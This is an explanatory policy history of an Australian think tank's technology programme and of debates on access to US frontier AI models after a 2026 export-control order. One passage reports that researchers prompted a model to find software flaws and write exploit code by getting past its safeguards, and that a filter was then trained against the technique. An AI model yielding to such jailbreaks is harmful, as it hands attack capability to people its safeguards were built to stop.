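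He gave no names or data for that forecast. He also said that China was building many chip factories because Huawei, its largest telecommunications equipment maker, could no longer get what it needed. Green took this as a sign of weakness, but it is also the risk Atkinson described, since a country that cannot buy chips has more reason to make them. A lead in chip manufacturing also does not guarantee an equal lead in AI, because developers may stockpile chips, rent computers abroad or find ways to train models with less computing power.

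Hammond-Errey cautioned about copying the chip controls for other technologies. The controls work because very few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. Big data, AI and biotechnology generally have no such bottleneck. Matheny had argued in July that governments could still use the chip bottleneck to govern AI. Large models need concentrated computing power, so cloud companies could check who their customers were and whether they were designing a medicine or training a cyber weapon. He did not explain how a provider would tell the two apart, which would be difficult if a customer were training a general-purpose model capable of both.

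Green was struck by how much the guests agreed. All were Australians or Americans who worked in government, technology companies or policy institutes, so some of that agreement probably came from the choice of guests.

### Standards, cables and trust

Hunter placed the turning point for decoupling in the international bodies that set technical standards. A standard such as Wi-Fi specifies how equipment must behave so that products from different makers work together. Changing a standard is expensive once manufacturers have built to it, so the people who write it can settle questions of privacy or security for years. Hunter believed these bodies had stopped being neutral several years earlier.

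Green saw international standard-setting as divided between rival blocs, not dominated by China and Russia. In his view, those two countries wanted telecommunications standards that would suit state surveillance, and he no longer expected a single global set. He wanted Australia, Japan, the United States, Europe and Canada to work together more closely. He said Japan had raised the alarm first and had tried to organise a response through the G7 and the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) while the Trump administration neglected multilateral meetings. Hammond-Errey pointed to the role of national bodies such as Standards Australia, which had estimated that the world would need 4,000 new standards in ten years.

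Neither said who should do what, or who would pay. Matheny had been more practical, saying that the American standards institute sometimes had no money to send anyone to a meeting, or sent one person when it needed three experts. Paying for engineers to attend is a modest reform that Australia and Japan could make without waiting for a new alliance.

The speakers discussed the risks to undersea cables but did not produce a plan to address them. Alex Lynch of Google compared the cables and data centres that carry internet traffic to shipping routes, with chokepoints that an enemy could exploit. He hoped that Australia would play a large part in making the network more resilient, but did not know how. Hammond-Errey cited reporting that tension between the United States and China had already changed the routes of some cables. Green recalled that a dispute over a cable to the Pacific island of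 Yap had almost caused a war in the 1920s.

Polling by the Centre found that people in Australia, Japan and the United States trusted American technology much more than Chinese technology. Hammond-Errey thought that this personal trust was also part of decoupling, and wanted governments to teach people, particularly older people, more about data and cyber security. Hunter did not want ordinary users to worry about where a phone was made, because they could protect it themselves. Green, by contrast, thought that democracies had restricted Huawei in their 5G mobile networks because they feared its reach into everyday devices, even though its equipment was cheaper and available sooner. These positions are compatible, because a person can update a phone but cannot inspect the network it connects to.

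Hammond-Errey also warned against what she saw as an American habit of calling every technology critical, because protecting each one costs money and restricts useful research. She said Australia should make its own list because it had its own economy, geography and interests. Green conceded that Australia had little market power outside quantum technology and nanotechnology, but thought American policymakers listened to it because of the alliance and Five Eyes.

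### Making AUKUS work

Several guests also discussed AUKUS Pillar II. Hunter expected it to fill gaps in cooperation without changing the daily work of Five Eyes. Gordon liked its ambition but feared that each country would develop technologies separately and hope they would fit together. She compared it with the American moon landing, where engineers could tell from a single goal which problems they needed to solve. She said AUKUS needed a common framework for sharing that included private companies, because they controlled much of the technology.

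American export law was one obstacle to such a framework. The United States Studies Centre's *Breaking the barriers* urged Congress to consider a law clarifying the executive branch's power to simplify export controls among the three allies.

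## What the Centre did on technology after Hammond-Errey left

Hammond-Errey left the Centre between late January and July 2024. The last podcast episode under the Centre's name came out on 22 January, and by July the Lowy Institute was describing her as having "previously established" the Emerging Technology Program. By then she had founded Strat Futures, which advises organisations on technology, intelligence and security. She also taught postgraduate cyber security at the University of Sydney.

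Hammond-Errey covered AI safety in "Byte-sized Diplomacy", her column for the Lowy Institute. In about September 2024 she suggested that Australia set up an AI safety institute, a public body that studies and tests advanced models, as the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and Singapore already had. She thought it might find problems that existing regulators could not handle alone, work with its foreign counterparts and help build public trust. She cited a survey in which 64 per cent of Australians said AI made them nervous. Australia has since created an institute, although a 2026 report for the Centre argued for a much narrower role than she had proposed.

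### The revised agenda

The programme continued after its founder left. The Centre placed its work under Economic Security and rewrote its statement of purpose, probably in 2024. The new statement listed three areas: AI; "dual-use" technologies, which have both civilian and military applications; and clean energy, trade and export controls. It dropped big data and electronic warfare, two of the four original examples. Clean energy and export controls both partly concern trade, which fits the programme's placement under Economic Security.

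The Centre also planned to host four visiting fellows that year, with US State Department funding, to speak in Australian debates on AI, export controls and climate technology. The US government had a direct interest in the discussion because it writes the export controls that Australians were debating.

*Why Australia shouldn’t pursue sovereign AI*, which the Centre published, apparently in 2024, argued against building Australian foundation models, the large general models that other developers adapt for particular tasks. Building one takes data, capital, expertise and fast computers. According to the article, Australia had too little data, and its taxpayers might refuse to fund the rest when Saudi Arabia alone was planning to invest US$40 billion in AI. The article also warned that if many governments subsidised models, some might dump their surplus on the world market, where criminals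 could get it more easily. It acknowledged the security worry about relying on foreign models, but included no plan for what Australia would do if the United States withdrew them.

On 7 May 2025 the United States Studies Centre brought 60 experts to Sydney for a Track 1.5 dialogue on AI, with support from Microsoft and the Australian industry department. It was the first in a series on economic security. Speakers included Jade Leung, chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the US National Security Council. Participants could repeat what they heard but could not identify who had said it, so the published record lists themes without showing how many people agreed with them.

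Some of those themes were new for the Centre. The record lists loss of human control over advanced AI, independent risk assessments and ways to keep the technology from criminals as good subjects for international cooperation. Participants were relaxed about Australia's own choices. They estimated that the leading laboratories were about six months ahead of their competitors and thought the gap was shrinking. According to the record, using AI widely is more important than having the most advanced models for countries that are not technological superpowers. A year later, the Centre's publications treated a two-month delay as a security problem.

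### Olivia Shen and the new programme

The Centre appointed Olivia Shen to direct the renamed Strategic Technologies Program from June, almost certainly in 2025. It was still using the old name in October 2024, and the Centre's *Olivia Shen* listed her as director by October 2025. She had led data science and AI strategy at the Department of Home Affairs and had studied the ethics of AI in national security as a Fulbright scholar in Washington. She also spent the summer of 2023 at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. Shen had already worked directly on AI policy, unlike Hammond-Errey, who had come to AI through intelligence and data.

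Her staff include Johanna Lim, a research associate who studies AI, data centres and their effects on energy systems, according to the Sustainable Building Awards' *Johanna Lim*.

The United States Studies Centre's *Strategic Technologies* sets out four areas of work:

- global competition in AI and its supply chains
- the spread of technology through Australia and the Indo-Pacific
- the development and purchase of dual-use technology, especially under AUKUS Pillar II
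- the effects of export controls

The new name suits the subject better than "emerging" did, since a technology can be strategic whether or not it is new. The programme no longer lists clean energy, and it now lists AI first. It also says it will promote Australia's "sovereign capability", a phrase that neither earlier statement used. It still does not list testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, although Shen spoke of "the right guardrails" when she was appointed.

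In May 2026 the Centre held another Track 1.5 dialogue on AI, this time in Canberra, in partnership with the federal foreign affairs and industry departments. The Centre's *Shaping the future of AI* reports on the discussions of Australia's role and its influence in the region. The following month the United States cut off foreign access to two of the world's most capable AI models.

### The restrictions of June 2026

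The American company Anthropic released two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to find and repair weaknesses in software. Anthropic called this arrangement Project Glasswing.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received an order at 5.21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Saturday morning in Sydney, to suspend access for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real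 time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

| Date in 2026 (US time) | What happened | Customers with access |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | Fable: the general public; Mythos: selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposed export controls | None |
| 26 June | The government approved Mythos for some American organisations | Mythos: more than 100 US companies and agencies; Fable: none |
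| 30 June | The government lifted the controls | Fable: none until the next day |
| 1 July | Anthropic restored access | Fable: users worldwide; Mythos: approved partners |

The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same. Anthropic nonetheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also rejected harmless requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

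The order shows that Washington was willing to exclude all foreigners, including citizens of its Five Eyes and AUKUS partners. But for the first two weeks Americans were no better off than Australians. Access was most clearly unequal after 26 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counted more than 100 American companies and agencies with access to Mythos, but on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its international partners.

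Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot, academics at Queensland University of Technology, noted a legal debate over whether export controls apply to someone who uses a model remotely while the model stays in the United States. They expected the US government to change the regulations if it lost a challenge on that point.

### The Centre's case for negotiated access

The United States Studies Centre responded around the end of June with an article on what Australia should do next. Its tone was less relaxed than that of Richard Marles, the defence minister, who had called the controls "teething problems" and said that Australia should "build some agency" in AI. Australian organisations had already waited two months for an earlier restricted model, Mythos Preview, and the White House was now limiting OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to approved American organisations. These delays matter because the models are very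 good at finding software flaws, and a defender without one may be slower to find them than an attacker who has one.

The article still advised against building frontier AI, the most capable models available at a given time. It cited a forecast that training such a model would cost more than US$1 billion by 2027. France, Japan, South Korea, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates had spent billions on domestic AI without matching the leading American or Chinese models.

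The billion-dollar figure is the weaker part of this argument, since Australia is already spending A$9.9 billion over ten years to expand the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber capabilities. A country at the frontier also has to buy chips, compete for scarce researchers and train a new model whenever its rivals do. The record of the other six countries is better evidence that Australia would struggle.

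The article proposed two ways to share American models. Under priority access, trusted allies would get the most powerful ones first. Britain was reportedly already lobbying for a list of approved countries. Under tiered access, the strongest models would go only to security agencies and vetted organisations that use them for defence. A Melbourne software company might benefit from priority access, but under tiered access it could wait months while the Australian Signals Directorate used the model. The article also recommended that independent experts, including Australia's AI Safety Institute, examine alleged jailbreaks so that governments would block models only on evidence.

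### Merchant's plan for managed dependence

Hannah Merchant turned this position into a detailed strategy in *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, which the United States Studies Centre published on 20 August 2026. Merchant was a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Shen had spent the summer of 2023.

She argued that Australia depends on American companies for computing power as well as AI models. A model needs powerful hardware each time it answers a request, and American firms control most of the suitable hardware in Australia. Hammond-Errey and Barrett had preferred an Australian-controlled cloud for the intelligence agencies, but the Australian government chose Amazon to run its Top Secret cloud, which is due to open in 2027. It has no alternative at that classification. The data will stay in Australia, but the US government could still put pressure on Amazon.

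Australia could keep copies of some models on its own computers. Anyone can download an "open-weight" model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters, and a company could install a closed model inside a classified facility. Merchant thought neither option would solve the problem. Open models trail the best closed ones, and any copy becomes outdated unless the developer supplies new versions.

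By "managed dependence" she meant accepting this reliance but bargaining over its terms. Australia should seek models as capable as those Americans can use at home, and a reliable American supply of computing inside Australia for sensitive work. She made six recommendations, the first three about agreements and the others about bargaining power:

- **The US government.** Finish the Technology Prosperity Deal that the two countries agreed to develop in October 2025, and use it to exempt Australia from export controls on frontier models.
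- **AI companies.** Negotiate prompt access to new models, installation on classified systems and a price ceiling for Australian customers.
- **Cloud companies.** Make planning approvals and grid connections for data centres depend on commitments about capacity, continuity and price for sensitive users.
- **Gallium.** Support a second plant, at Pinjarra in Western Australia, to produce this metal for computer chips. It would raise Australia's projected share of supply from outside China from 32 to 55 per cent.
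- **Training.** Host the data centres where American companies train new frontier models, with faster approvals, strict security and special copyright arrangements.
- **The AI Safety Institute.** Limit its work to national security tests, and have it lead joint Five Eyes evaluations of adversaries' models.

The export exemption has a precedent in AUKUS, under which the United States certified Australia's export controls as comparable to its own, making Australia eligible to trade in defence goods without licences. The company agreements would need to go much further than Australia's agreement with Anthropic, which covers safety research, economic data and forecasts of infrastructure needs.

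Merchant's advice on the safety institute partly reflects its small budget, which limits how much it can take on. The institute has A$7.5 million a year, compared with about A$132 million for its British counterpart. Her advice would leave public trust and gaps in regulation, the problems Hammond-Errey raised in 2024, to other parts of government.

The bargaining assets are less certain. The gallium figures are based on every announced plant opening on time and running at full capacity. A training centre would be expensive for an American company to abandon, but hosting it would not by itself give Australians a right to use the models trained there. Merchant also ruled out threatening to withhold minerals or sites, because a threat would damage the trust that makes Australia valuable to the United States. Australia would have to hope that American officials considered the harm of upsetting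 a close ally before they acted, but in June they restricted every ally at once. Merchant noted that Washington had been able to suspend its technology deal with Britain over unrelated trade issues, which is why she wanted Australia's deal to stand alone.

### The case for an Australian fallback

Two articles in The Strategist, the commentary site of Hammond-Errey's former employer ASPI, had already made the opposing case. One, *To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most* (2026), appeared on 15 June, three days after the order, as a reply to another think tank's report. Its objection that a government can lose the access it negotiates, whatever it has signed, also applies to Merchant's plan. The article argued that access ends suddenly, leaving no time to adapt, and that Australia's minerals and data centre sites are useful but cannot force the owner of an irreplaceable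 model to share it. It concluded that "managed dependency is not enough" and that Australia should decide which capabilities it must control, then build and maintain those at home.

*Not at the frontier, but at least Australian*, published in The Strategist on 1 July 2026, was more specific. It called for core government, the payments system, grid control and defence to keep working through any foreign shutdown. Under its proposals, technology companies that build data centres in Australia would reserve part of the computing power for Australian use. The government would also buy a stake in an Australian AI developer, become the developer's main customer and run its own most sensitive work on a model hosted on Australian servers.

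The article's example was Mistral, a French company founded in 2023. In December 2025 the French armed forces ministry agreed to buy AI services from Mistral on condition that they ran entirely on French-controlled infrastructure. Mistral's models are not the world's best, but the US government cannot switch them off. Australia might not have to start from nothing. Hyland-Wood and her colleagues cited Apertus, a Swiss model released in 2025, as an example of what open-source methods can produce.

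Merchant replied to this kind of proposal, though not to these articles. She thought Mistral was falling further behind, and that a weaker model could not replace a frontier one when access was cut. She is probably right about cyber defence, because an attacker with a better model may find flaws that the defender's model misses. But much government work is less competitive, and a department that uses AI to sort applications or summarise documents could carry on with last year's model, with some loss of quality.

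She also objected that Australian-owned data centres would still need American chips, so Australia would only exchange one dependence for another. But a ban on new chips would leave the installed ones running, probably for years, whereas the June order stopped access to Fable within hours. That is a good reason to keep a fallback for essential services while negotiating for the best models. Neither article in The Strategist estimated what a fallback would cost. Merchant cited a proposal for government-owned "AI factories" at A$4.5–5 billion over five years and dismissed the likely result as "sub-frontier capability at best", but the July article called for nothing more than that.

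The Australian government has moved some way towards building. In the *ANU Crawford School of Public Policy Annual Lecture* in August 2026, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, said that capabilities that had seemed out of reach a year earlier now looked "more feasible", because the best open models were close to the frontier at about a third of the price. He was mainly concerned with income. By his rough estimate, only 15 cents of each dollar paid to a frontier AI company goes to electricity and the physical data centre, so a country that merely hosts the machines earns little. He wanted to require large cloud companies to give Australian start-ups and researchers access to computing power. He also endorsed the prime minister's refusal to weaken creators' rights in return for investment, which may rule out the copyright arrangements in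 Merchant's training plan.
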